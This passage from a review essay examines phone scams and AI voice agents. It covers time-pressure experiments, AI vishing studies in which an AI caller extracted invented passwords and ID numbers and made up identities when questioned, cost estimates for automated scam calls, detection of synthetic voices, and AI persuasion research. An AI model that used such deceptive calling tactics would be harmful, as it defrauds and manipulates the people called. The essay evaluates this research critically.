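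The time limit was generous. For each question, Lyu and colleagues used the unhurried group's average time, rounded up, so an average of 36 seconds became a limit of 40. Most people could probably have finished in that time. But the participants with the limit reported feeling more pressure, and the researchers had warned them that unanswered questions might affect their payment. The harm may therefore have come as much from feeling hurried or worrying about money as from a shortage of time. A scam caller could create the same feeling without speaking fast or setting a strict deadline.

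Refusing is easier when people are only judging a scenario than when someone is asking them for money. Lyu and colleagues describe a laboratory simulation by Dong Hanchen that came closer to a real loss. Participants were more willing to transfer money under time pressure.

### Why hurrying might reduce checking

The usual explanation is that examining a message takes time and effort, so people in a hurry rely on whatever is easiest to notice. According to the review *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*, readers of phishing emails concentrate on the urgent wording and tend to overlook the sender, grammar and spelling. The review also describes a proposal that people under time pressure are influenced less by the quality of an argument and more by the apparent credibility of its source and the behaviour of other people. If so, a false badge number should work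 better on someone in a hurry.

Testing this proposal would require varying authority and thinking time together. Wood, Liu and colleagues varied authority alongside a deadline and found that no combination had an effect, but their readers could take as long as they liked. The two experiments that limited thinking time didn't vary authority. Their participants made judgements but couldn't phone a bank or look up an agency, so the results can't show directly that hurried people check less.

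Some indirect evidence supports the explanation. Jones, Towse and colleagues gave some participants three problems with tempting wrong answers, much like the riddles in the listening experiments. Those who solved more of them were also better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones, although the correlation was modest (0.26). *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing* (Lawson, 2025) describes research by Milena Head's team at McMaster University in which people became worse at spotting suspicious messages while busy with other demanding tasks. A person on the phone is in a similar position if they have to plan a reply while the caller is still talking.

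Slower decisions aren't always better. In the eye-tracking study *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), people who clicked a phishing link but went no further had spent less time reading the email, on average, than people who fell for the scam completely. Lyu and colleagues cite a similar finding that people who recognised fraudulent websites had noticed fewer warning signs than people who didn't, perhaps because one strong sign was enough for them to stop looking. Someone who hangs up as soon as a caller mentions gift cards has also made the right decision with little deliberation.

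Quick decisions also led to mistakes in the eye-tracking study. For one email with a familiar layout, the people who fell for it had looked at it for an average of 2.5 seconds. Rajagulasingam and Taylor (2021), in *The roles of self-control, need for cognition, impulsivity and viewing time*, found that students who looked at emails for longer judged them more accurately, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.29. But they let students choose how long to look, up to 14 seconds, so the more conscientious ones may have looked longer and judged better.

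Acting quickly probably does the least harm when a person already has a good rule, such as never reading out a security code, and the most harm when their first impression is wrong. Paying more attention may not correct that impression. *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* reports no difference in intention to respond between people directed to the exact details of a scam letter and people directed to its general meaning. The experiment had no group without instructions, so both kinds of attention may have helped equally or not at all.

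### From print to a phone call

The pressure in these experiments was weak compared with that of a scam call. Even the hurried participants had about eight seconds for each email, and nobody was waiting for their answer. A caller expects an answer almost at once and can renew the pressure with each sentence, which a printed deadline can't do.

Strong emotion also fades unless it is renewed. Across all participants in Kircanski and colleagues' study, the excitement that the game produced had disappeared by the second half of a session lasting about 35 minutes, and the anger had weakened. A caller who notices a target calming down can bring in a new threat, as the supposed court official did with the reporter in Portugal. Kircanski and colleagues advise people to put off financial decisions until they are calm, ideally until the next day. A payment delay would enforce such a wait, but the study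 did not test whether waiting helps.

Participants in these experiments could resist the pressure without offending anyone, but someone on the phone may have to hang up on a person who has been friendly and might be genuine. For people who hate being rude, reluctance to offend the caller could matter more than the lack of time, and a countdown on a screen doesn't reproduce that reluctance.

A caller can avoid some of the suspicion that urgency arouses in print. A phishing email uses the same level of urgency for every reader and loses those who find it excessive. A caller who hears doubt can slow down, apologise and offer to explain again. Experiments with fixed messages may underestimate how well a skilled caller can use pressure, because their results include every reader for whom the level of urgency was wrong.

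People in experiments are also unusually alert. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, another phishing study, acknowledges that telling participants about the study's aims makes them more suspicious and more analytical. Often half the emails in such tests are fake, far more than in an ordinary inbox. On a real call, nobody asks the target to decide whether it is a scam, so the target may never consider the possibility. Time pressure could then do more harm than it does in the laboratory, by keeping people from considering it at all. It could also do less harm, because people may be doing little careful thinking for it to disrupt.

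Bevis and colleagues' comparison of live and delayed conversations was too small to isolate the effect of live interaction. Lyu and colleagues, whose participants couldn't interact with the fraudster, recommend simulating the exchange between scammer and victim. Researchers could do this with a typed chat in which some volunteers have to reply within seconds and others can answer the next day. They could then count how many in each group look up the organisation before responding. Repeating the experiment with live calls for one group and voice messages for the other would show whether a voice adds anything to the pressure to reply.

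## Experiments with AI voices in scam scenarios

Researchers have tested AI voices in scam scenarios in two main ways. Some play recordings to volunteers and ask what they would do, which makes it easy to compare many voices but removes the pressure to answer a caller. Others have an AI phone volunteers and talk with them, but the secrets the volunteers could reveal are made up.

### What 4,100 people said they would do

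In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,100 American adults to 37 conditions, or about 110 people per condition if the groups were equal. Each person heard one recording or read one transcript, rated the caller, and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The AI voices came from Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Meta's Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. Human speakers provided a baseline.

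The 16.5% compliance rate across the five scam scenarios includes participants who answered "unsure" as well as those who answered "yes". Someone who is unsure about a call may phone the bank or ask a relative, as fraud advice recommends, and still be counted as compliant. The rate is also based only on what people said about an imagined call.

| Scenario | Odds of complying, relative to the MasterCard call | Rates for particular voices |
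|---|---|---|
| MasterCard account problem | 1 | |
| Gmail account support | No significant difference | |
| Request for a donation | About 3 | 32.6% with a human voice |
| Police and a grandmother | 3.1 | 24.1% with a human voice |
| Sister in distress | 5.33 | 36.1% with a cloned voice |

The call with the sister's cloned voice succeeded a little under four times as often as the MasterCard call. The odds ratio of 5.33 compares the odds of compliance rather than the rates. The sister call's compliance rate of 36.1% equals odds of 36.1 to 63.9, or about 0.56. Dividing that by 5.33 gives odds of roughly 0.11 for the MasterCard call, or a compliance rate of about 10%.

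The story clearly matters. The MasterCard, Gmail and donation calls all used the same five AI voices, so the voices can't explain the threefold difference in odds between the donation and MasterCard calls. The sister scenario combined a different story with a cloned voice, so its high rate of 36.1% doesn't show how much the cloning added. Comparing it with the highest rate for a human voice, 32.6%, doesn't show which kind of voice works better either, because that rate was for the donation request.

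The sister scenario also left out the main advantage of cloning, a familiar voice. Listeners heard a recording prepared for the study and had to imagine that they recognised it as their sister's. A real target might comply far more readily, or might notice a turn of phrase that the sister would never use. *It Really Worked!* came closer to a real scam, because participants received calls in the cloned voice of a relative or friend, from a number they trusted. It had only 14 participants, in seven pairs, so it can describe how people react but can't give a reliable success rate.

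Fear and a poor phone line may be enough to make a stranger sound like a relative, even without voice cloning. In July 2026, someone posing as a doctor phoned an 80-year-old woman on Germany's Baltic coast and said that her granddaughter had killed someone in an accident. A woman then came on the line, pretending to be the older woman's daughter. She sounded so much like the real daughter that the older woman went to get money for bail, according to a police statement quoted in Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone*. On the way she met her grandson, who called the police. Nobody checked whether the caller had used AI.

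### How the AI voices compared with human ones

In neutral recordings with no scam, Sesame's AI voice and a cloned ElevenLabs voice both seemed about as human as a real speaker. In the scam recordings, Heiding and colleagues found that some AI systems, especially Sesame, scored about the same as human callers and occasionally slightly higher.

Similar ratings don't establish that the voices are equally effective. With about 110 people in each condition, two compliance rates near the average would have to differ by roughly ten percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so an AI voice could be noticeably more or less effective than a human one without the experiment detecting it. The results may also be out of date, since OpenAI released GPT-Live two days before the paper appeared.

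Ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted whether people said they would comply better than ratings of how human the caller seemed, whether people thought the caller was a person or an AI. Criminals may therefore gain more from a better script than from a more realistic voice. But the same people rated the caller and said whether they would comply, and someone who has decided to comply is likely to call the caller persuasive, so both answers may mostly reflect a single reaction. Ratings of sentiment, trustworthiness and human-likeness were also correlated, so their effects are hard to separate.

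The difference between the donation and MasterCard calls is better evidence that content matters, because the stories were randomly assigned. But it doesn't show that the voice is unimportant, since a flat, mechanical voice might lower the persuasiveness ratings of even a good story.

### Hearing the scam and reading it

This experiment is especially relevant to the medium effect because some participants read transcripts of the same scam conversation that others heard. Geipel and Keysar made a similar comparison with riddles. The 16.5% compliance rate is an overall figure that doesn't show whether readers and listeners differed, so the best evidence on the medium comes from participants' ratings and from interviews.

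People rated callers in the scam conversations lower than callers in the neutral ones on all four qualities, whether they heard or read the conversations, so the request itself aroused suspicion. They identified 70.3% of AI callers by ear and 53.0% from text. Guessing would give 50% if there were only two possible answers.

Heiding and colleagues also interviewed 12 people. Several said that something in the AI's voice made them more suspicious of the scam, while the same words in writing seemed less obviously artificial. The paper presents this as support for the view that voice is an especially powerful medium because listeners use it to judge whether to trust someone, although the voice made these interviewees less trusting.

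This is a reason to doubt that speech always lowers people's guard. A spoken message can make a person miss a false premise, as in Geipel and Keysar's experiments, and still reveal that a machine is speaking. Which effect matters more will probably depend on how good the voice is. If AI voices lose the qualities that bothered the interviewees, listeners will no longer have that warning, but any disadvantage of listening will remain.

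Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this reaction is, and a suspicious person may still comply. A criminal writing an email would also leave out the greetings and hesitations found in a phone transcript, and might add a logo or a link. Comparing a call with its transcript can therefore help isolate the effect of hearing the words, but it can't show whether a criminal would do better with a call or an email.

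### An AI that phoned 240 volunteers

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues used an AI to phone 240 volunteers who were playing a secretary at an invented company. Each volunteer took three calls. In two, the AI played a harmless caller, such as a courier who needed the company's address. In the other, it tried to obtain the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's password or the secretary's Social Security number, all fictitious. The volunteers didn't know the callers were AI or that one of them was malicious.

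The researchers ran the experiment four times with 60 new people, giving stronger warnings each time. They counted an attack as successful if the transcript of the call contained the secret.

| Instructions to the secretary | Phone number | Social Security number | Password | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
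| Examples of confidential information added | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Video about phone scams against the company added | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

In total, 124 people (52%) disclosed the requested information to the AI. Disclosure fell as the warnings became stronger, but the four groups took part one after another, so people were not randomly assigned to the warnings.

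The results for the phone number suggest that some people hadn't realised it was secret. A general instruction to protect confidential information made almost no difference, and 17 of 20 people still gave out the number. Only 8 of 20 did so when the instructions specifically mentioned direct phone numbers. Many secretaries give their boss's number to plausible business contacts as a normal part of their work, so the high initial rate is poor evidence that the call prevented people from thinking.

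The role-play probably raised disclosure in other ways too. Across the four groups, 40 of the 80 people asked for a Social Security number gave the invented one. When Harris and colleagues' human callers asked students for their real numbers, one in 58 complied. The people and stories were different, but an obvious explanation for much of the gap is that the volunteers had nothing to lose. They also had the secrets in front of them, their job was to help callers, and they may have felt that refusing would spoil the study.

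Recruitment may also have affected the result. Of the 1,099 people who started on the recruitment website, 781 left without submitting anything. Those who stayed had agreed in advance that they might take part in studies involving deception. Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't be directly extrapolated to the real world.

### How the volunteers resisted

Of the 116 people who didn't disclose the secret, 48 put the caller off by saying they weren't authorised or something similar, offering to pass the call to a colleague, or asking for the request by email. The AI then hung up. A phone call is supposed to make this sort of delay difficult, but these volunteers managed it without having to accuse anyone of lying.

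However, the participants could refuse more easily than a real victim could. The researchers had told the AI to be pleasant and not to insist too much, whereas a criminal would be more likely to claim that the matter was urgent, as the callers in the Dark Reading reporter's case did. A secretary can also cite company policy as a reason to refuse, which someone called at home about their own bank account can't do.

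Longer calls were slightly less likely to succeed. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that more time gives people more chances to notice the scam. But the AI ended the call once it had the secret, so calls were short when people gave in quickly and longer when they questioned the caller. This would produce the same pattern even if the extra time had no effect on anyone's judgement.

The AI could answer questions that nobody had prepared it for. When volunteers asked for identification, it made up a full name, a job title, an email address and a direct line. But when one volunteer asked whether it knew the chief executive's name, it invented one, and the volunteer ended the call. Targets can also check invented answers.

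Some people complied despite feeling uncomfortable. One volunteer, who worked for an IT company, gave out the chief executive's number even though, as the volunteer wrote, the company never gives it out by phone, "especially not to someone who doesn't know their name". About 35% of all participants chose "felt somewhat obliged or interested" as their reason for sharing or withholding information, but that answer combines two motives, so it is unclear how many felt pressed to reply.

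Recognising the AI did not reliably protect people either. After learning that the callers were AI, 82% of the 240 volunteers, or about 197, said they had suspected it immediately or after a few exchanges. Since 124 volunteers gave away the secret, at least 81 must have both reported early suspicion and given it away. Some may have exaggerated how early they noticed, and some may have become suspicious in a different call from the malicious one. Still, a secretary who thinks a courier company uses an AI to make calls has no particular reason to distrust it. The volunteers needed to know whether the caller had a right to the information.

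This experiment used a language model from late 2023, so its failures are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The main trial also had no human callers, so the 52% can't show whether the AI was more or less effective than a person would have been. Figueiredo and colleagues tested human callers only in a smaller, separate test.

### Telling AI voices from human ones

How accurately people identify AI voices depends on discrimination, their ability to tell AI from human voices, and response bias, their general tendency to give one answer over the other. The d′ score from the time-pressure experiments measures discrimination separately from response bias.

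Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, report an accuracy of 37.5% for scam recordings and describe it as below chance. They played 16 short clips to 22 people. Human speakers and AI voices read the same four scripts, calmly and urgently, and listeners could answer "AI", "human" or "uncertain", with "uncertain" counted as wrong. A person who answered "uncertain" for a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest would be right 37.5% of the time on average, so the low score doesn't mean that people were systematically mistaken. The listeners could hardly tell the voices apart (their d′ was about zero) and leaned mildly towards answering "human".

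Listeners often relied on pauses, breathing and filler words as signs of a human speaker. Bhatti and colleagues had written the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both the human and AI voices, so those words couldn't help listeners tell them apart. Listeners were also suspicious of voices that sounded too smooth, and they thought several human recordings sounded robotic. The study used only two human speakers, both reading a script aloud. People might find it easier to recognise a human who is talking naturally or answering an unexpected question.

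A much larger study found that people could somewhat distinguish real voices from fake ones, but less well than in the past. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people in an online game. Half the clips were real and half came from 138 speech synthesis and voice conversion systems. Players could replay a clip as often as they liked and learned the right answer after each guess. Compared with a similar game in 2021, accuracy on fake voices barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

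At the 2021 rates, someone who listened to 100 fake clips and 100 real ones would correctly identify 73 of the fakes and mistake 27 of the real voices for fakes. At the 2026 rates, they would identify 71 fakes and mistake 36 real voices for fakes. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing scepticism and say that people have not become worse at detecting the signs of synthetic speech.

The results suggest that people became more suspicious and also worse at telling these fakes from these real voices. People who become readier to answer "fake" should catch more fakes as well as reject more real voices. If listeners had kept their 2021 ability and become suspicious enough to reject 36 real voices, they would have caught about 80 of the 100 fakes, on the usual assumptions behind d′. They caught only 71. The table shows the decline in ability as a fall in d′, calculated from the published percentages.

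| Voices | AI voices called AI | Human voices called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 |
| Commercial systems in the 2026 game | 61.3% | 35.9% | 0.65 |
| Cloned voices in a 2025 Queen Mary study | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |

Notebookcheck reports that people in a Queen Mary University of London study judged cloned voices human 58% of the time and real voices 62%. The clones used about four minutes of speech from each person, so they may be better than clones a criminal could make from a short recording.

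Players' accuracy in the online game probably fell partly because the fakes improved. Players caught 75.4% of the fakes from an older type of speech synthesiser but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which a criminal can easily buy. The game also showed players the harder fakes more often. Some of the real recordings had also changed since 2021. If the newer ones were noisier or more unusual, players could have rejected more of them without becoming more sceptical in everyday life. The players had chosen to play a game about fake voices, so they weren't a cross-section of the public.

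Heiding and colleagues' participants were more inclined to answer "AI". They correctly identified 70.3% of the AI voices but only 24.3% to 45.8% of the human voices. Randomly labelling 70% of all voices as AI would have worked about as well. Participants who often used AI were no better at spotting AI voices than those who never used it.

Response bias evidently varies with the setting. Bhatti and colleagues' listeners tended to answer "human", while the players in Müller and Choong's game tended to answer "fake". In everyday life, people may not think to ask whether a voice is synthetic. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) cites research in which listeners who weren't paying attention to whether speech was synthetic detected it at close to chance, and argues that tests overestimate how well people can detect it. The target of a scam call also can't replay the caller or learn whether each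 guess was right. In Müller and Choong's game, practice with that feedback raised accuracy from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen.

Mistaking a human for an AI can also do harm. A person who is suspicious of all voices may hang up on a relative who really needs help or a bank employee reporting a real theft. Correctly recognising a human voice also does not protect the listener if the caller is a criminal.

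### What an automated call costs

Figueiredo and colleagues estimated that a successful attack cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how strongly they had warned the volunteers. The matching success rates were 77% and 33%, so each call cost about 39 cents in both cases. If only one call in a hundred succeeded, each success would cost about $39. That could still be cheap for a bank password, but it excludes the cost of developing the system.

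Heiding and colleagues estimated that a human caller paid American wages would lose $27 an hour, while Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs would each make between $1 and $3. The other three systems would lose money. Developing an automated caller would take about 260 hours of an engineer's time, at a cost of $16,120. If the AI made calls day and night, it would recover that cost in 226 days with ElevenLabs, 282 with Gemini and 655 with Sesame.

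These payback times are for an AI that makes one call at a time. An operator running ten calls at once with ElevenLabs would recover the development cost in about 23 days if each line stayed as profitable. But profits of a dollar or two an hour could disappear if slightly fewer people paid than expected, and a survey about imagined calls is weak evidence of how many would pay.

American wages are also too high a benchmark for many scam operations. Heiding acknowledged in an online comment that a worker in the Philippines earning about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, though he expects this to change. Criminals who already have low-paid callers may therefore have little financial reason to replace them yet. AI may appeal more to those who can't recruit callers fluent in the victim's language, or who want to phone thousands of people in one afternoon.

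Field evidence from phishing emails already indicates that AI can make personalised fraud cheap. *AI Goes Phishing*, from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, describes an experiment with 7,700 people in which personalised emails raised click rates by a factor of 2.4. The voice experiments have no equivalent result from unsuspecting people. Also, a person who clicks on an email hasn't necessarily given anything away.

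Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main risk at present comes from cheap automation rather than "superhuman" persuasion, although they don't rule out such persuasion by future systems. Their results support this ranking. Some AI voices matched human ones in ratings of recordings, and an older AI got many volunteers to reveal invented secrets for less than a dollar a call. But neither experiment compared live AI and human callers on a large scale, so there is no good evidence yet that an AI is more effective per call than a person.

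## Voice agents that sell, collect debts and argue politics

Companies already use voice agents to sell loans, offer work to truck drivers and chase late payments, and researchers have had them argue about politics. These calls are lawful and mostly truthful, so they aren't phone scams, but they may still get people to agree to things they haven't thought about. A single sales call can combine honest persuasion with manipulation, for example by describing a loan accurately while letting the customer assume that a person is speaking.

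The commercial experiments have one clear advantage over staged AI scams, because the people who answered were deciding about their own money or work.

### Selling by phone

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to get a tightly scripted sales call for a loan renewal from either a chatbot or a human worker. Some of the customers called by the chatbot were told at the start that it was a chatbot, some were told later, and others were never told. The undisclosed chatbot was as effective at selling renewals as proficient workers and four times as effective as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

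The sales pitch was much the same whether or not customers knew they were talking to a chatbot, so worse arguments can't explain the drop. Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew were curt with the chatbot and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

Disclosure seems to have led many of these customers to dismiss the offer without weighing it, since their calls were much shorter. Choi and colleagues, who studied debt collection, describe the offer as attractive and say that customers responded within a minute, so some of those who refused may have turned down a loan they would have wanted. Disclosing later reduced sales less, but it is less useful to a customer who has already decided.

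Disclosure mattered much less in freight. In Xu, Dai and Yan's *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (2026), a chatbot called 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when it identified itself at the start. This figure and the 79.7% measure different things, since buying a loan is a bigger step than responding to a dispatcher. A driver who wants work also has a reason to keep listening, even to a chatbot.

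In the same experiment, adding filler words and interjections to the chatbot's speech made drivers over 5.6% more likely to respond and 10.1% more likely to show an intention to accept an order, and made conversations 24.9% longer. Xu and colleagues also found that drivers were more likely to disclose information to the more human-sounding chatbot. Filler words tell drivers nothing about the job, so the increase in intention to accept probably came from how the chatbot sounded. The fillers helped even when the chatbot had disclosed that it was a chatbot.

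Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls for *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* and found no voice that worked best everywhere. Statements worked better than questions, and gentle and stern tones both worked better than a flirtatious one. The effects varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether it was a weekend. With so many subgroups, some of these differences may be due to chance. But a company that makes this many calls can keep testing and give each kind of customer the voice that sells best, much as the operators of the Balonx phishing kit could compare scripts.

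None of these experiments had a group that received the same offer in writing, so they can't show whether voice sells better than text. Luo and colleagues' chatbot also predates current language models. On a newer benchmark, from *Selling in the Wild* (2026), the strongest of 15 models matched junior to intermediate salespeople in Chinese, but not experts. The benchmark's customers were simulated, so real ones might respond differently.

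### Collecting overdue debts

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers were much worse than humans at getting people to repay overdue debts. Unlike a loan renewal, which gives the customer something, repayment means parting with money. The study covered a large Chinese online lender whose AI phoned late borrowers in 2021 and 2022. The AI could recognise speech, but it sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories and replied from a script, in a voice that was easy to identify as a machine's.

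Each month the lender took a random tenth of the larger debts owed by people who were late for the second time. Human callers handled half of these debts from the start. The AI handled the other half for the first four days of calls before humans took over. Choi and colleagues compared the value of each group's repayments as a share of the amount originally overdue.

| Days overdue | How much less the lender collected when AI called first |
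|---|---|
| 2 (first day of calls) | 9 percentage points |
| 5 (last day of AI calls) | 12 points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 0.7 points |

On the first day, the AI collected about a third less than the humans did. After humans took over from the AI, they soon made up most of the difference, but a small gap remained a year later.

The lender also never passed a debt from the AI to a human if the borrower still owed 300 yuan (about $42) or less. Choi and colleagues compared debts just under this limit with debts just over it, which humans took over by the sixth day. The lender had collected 9 percentage points less on the debts left to the AI after a month and about 5 points less after a year.

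Humans did better partly because they put on more pressure. They phoned about 29% more often on the first day. They were also more likely to call the borrower's "emergency contacts", usually parents and colleagues, until April 2022, when the lender stopped all callers from doing this in the first few days of lateness. The AI's shortfall by the fourth day was 13.3 points before this change and 9.4 points afterwards. The company was also upgrading the AI over this period, so the new rule may not account for the whole improvement.

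The other main tactic of both the AI and the human callers was to get borrowers to promise to pay. Choi and colleagues found that, on the first call each borrower answered, 44% of those who spoke to the AI promised to pay, about 21 percentage points fewer than those who spoke to a human. Promises to the AI were also weaker. By the end of the day, people who had promised a human were 20 points more likely to have paid than people who had promised the AI. Among people who made no promise, the difference was only 6 points.

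Choi and colleagues suggest that breaking a promise to a machine feels less wrong than breaking one to a person. If so, some of the pressure on a phone call comes from a sense of obligation to the caller. The experiments with deadlines and countdowns couldn't test this kind of pressure, which can continue after the call, even when the borrower has had hours to think.

A simpler explanation is that the AI was bad at conversation. Its first answered calls lasted 28 seconds on average, about half a minute shorter than human calls made at similar times of day, and 22% of all its calls ended in a long silence. Borrowers weren't much more likely to hang up on it within ten seconds than on a human, so most gave it a chance to speak. To separate the two explanations, the lender would have needed humans reading the AI's script or an AI that sounded human. Luo and colleagues' undisclosed chatbot did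 as well as proficient workers, but it was offering something people might want, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments, by 2.3 percentage points for the next one and 1.3 points for the twelfth. Choi and colleagues interpret this as alienation from the company. But when these borrowers fell behind again, the lender normally had the AI make the first calls, so some may have learned that missing a payment led only to calls from a machine, at least for a few days.

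Choi and colleagues cite two other studies that come closer to comparing speech with writing. Laudenbach and Siegel found that calls from bank employees got more late borrowers to pay than reminders by post did, and that employees with likeable voices were especially effective. Karlan and colleagues found that text messages could also improve repayment, but only if they named the bank manager who had previously served the borrower. A likeable voice seems to help, but people can also feel an obligation to someone who contacts them in writing.

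### Changing political opinions by voice

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's voice could change the political preferences of more than 3,800 people in American states with safe Senate races. Participants listened to a clip of, or had a conversation with, either the AI or a human. The AI's clips shifted opinions 78% as much as the human clips, and its conversations 65% as much as the human conversations. A week later, the AI's effect had almost disappeared, at 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips.

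The AI came closer to human performance in recordings than in live conversation, perhaps because the human speakers were better at responding to what people said, though the difference could also be due to chance. GPT-4o has since been retired, so these results are now mostly of historical interest.

OpenAI rated persuasion risk as low for voice and just into the medium range for text. The two sets of tests used different political topics, and the text tests compared the AI with articles by professional writers while the voice tests compared it with human speakers, so the ratings don't show that text was more persuasive.

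OpenAI stopped rating models this way in 2025, when *Our updated Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion from the framework the company uses to prepare for severe harms. OpenAI now relies on its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework covers only risks that meet five criteria, including that the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable". A change in political opinion that fades within a week may not meet that criterion, but a bank transfer made during a call could.

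OpenAI has released newer voice models without publishing a similar test. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that testers looked for problems with scams and manipulation. This kind of testing can show whether a model will follow a request to manipulate someone, but not how well the manipulation would work. The system card includes no experiment on whether the model changes what people believe or do.

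Academic researchers have continued to run such experiments. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) recruited 616 people in Britain and asked them to rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Most then talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. The researchers assigned the AI one side, the other side or no position, and never told it to persuade anyone.

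The AI moved opinions by 0.96 points when it argued that feminism hadn't gone far enough, and by 0.38 points when it argued that feminism had gone too far. Even when it had no assigned position, it moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". A company could therefore influence its customers' opinions without intending to.

The more persuasive version of the AI relied more on evidence. It introduced new facts or examples in 98% of conversations and addressed the person's own reasons in 85%. The version arguing the other side did so in 88% and 52%. Flattery and avoiding disagreement made people feel that the AI agreed with them and was persuasive, but neither was detectably linked to how much their opinions changed. How convincing a voice agent seems is therefore a poor guide to how much it has influenced someone. However, the study covered only one topic, and good arguments may be easier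 to find for one side of it.

*The Sound of Persuasion*, from Brigham Young University, tests whether a voice's gender affects how persuasive it is. AI agents phoned 4,300 people and tried to change their minds about a political topic. All the agents used the same prompt, but the researchers randomly gave them a male or female voice. On average, the two were equally persuasive. Female voices did worse when they took positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes, but male voices did not. The sound of a voice can therefore affect how people respond to an argument, depending on what the argument is. Because everyone heard a voice, the experiment can't show whether the same argument would have worked better in writing.

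### The same agent in speech and in text

Few studies have compared an AI agent that talks with one that types. Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, describe earlier results as mixed and suggest that this may be partly due to the quality of the synthetic speech. In their experiment, 212 people interacted with an agent that recommended a camera. The agent used text, a standard synthetic voice, or a voice that varied its intonation according to what the person already knew.

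People who heard the voice with adapted intonation liked the camera's brand more than people who read the text. They also found the agent more human and its advice more personal, which seemed to explain the difference. Voorveld and colleagues conclude that synthetic speech has to reach a certain quality before it has this effect. The experiment measured attitudes to the brand, so it doesn't show whether listeners would buy an expensive camera without thinking or whether they paid less attention to its faults.

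A voice can also make information seem more reliable even when people can read it. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans used an imitation chatbot that answered either in text alone or in text with speech. Those who also heard the answers rated the chatbot as more human and its information as more accurate. Unlike people on the phone, they could reread the answers, so an inability to reread can't explain this result. Presumably the voice itself made the answers more credible.

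There is even less direct evidence from live conversations with current language models. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) included an audio group, but it had only 24 people, who could also read a transcript. The AI changed their opinions more than an unrelated conversation did, but the group was too small to show whether voice was more or less persuasive than text.

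### How AI beat expert persuaders in writing

The strongest evidence that AI can out-persuade people comes from text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, typed back and forth with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

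The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, although the canvassers had to type and may not have been able to use some of the skills they use when speaking to people.

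In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. The AI was better than canvassers at getting people to donate as well as at changing their survey answers, though the amounts were small.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to find out why the AI was better. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in less than a second. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They became slightly more persuasive, but chance could explain the improvement. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

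Slowing the AI down worked much better. When the researchers held it to about the same message length and writing speed as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People also rated its arguments weaker and said they had learned less, while other ratings, such as how much they enjoyed the conversation, fell by about half as much.

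Across the groups of humans and AIs, those who made more factual claims were more persuasive. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number, and people mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from false ones. The restricted AI differed from the ordinary one in both length and speed, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. But the experiment is good evidence that the AI's advantage depended on writing a lot in a short time.

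### Why speech could shrink this advantage

The AI writes much faster than a person, but on the phone both have to speak at a speed the listener can follow, so speech might remove some of the AI's advantage. This is an inference, because Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text.

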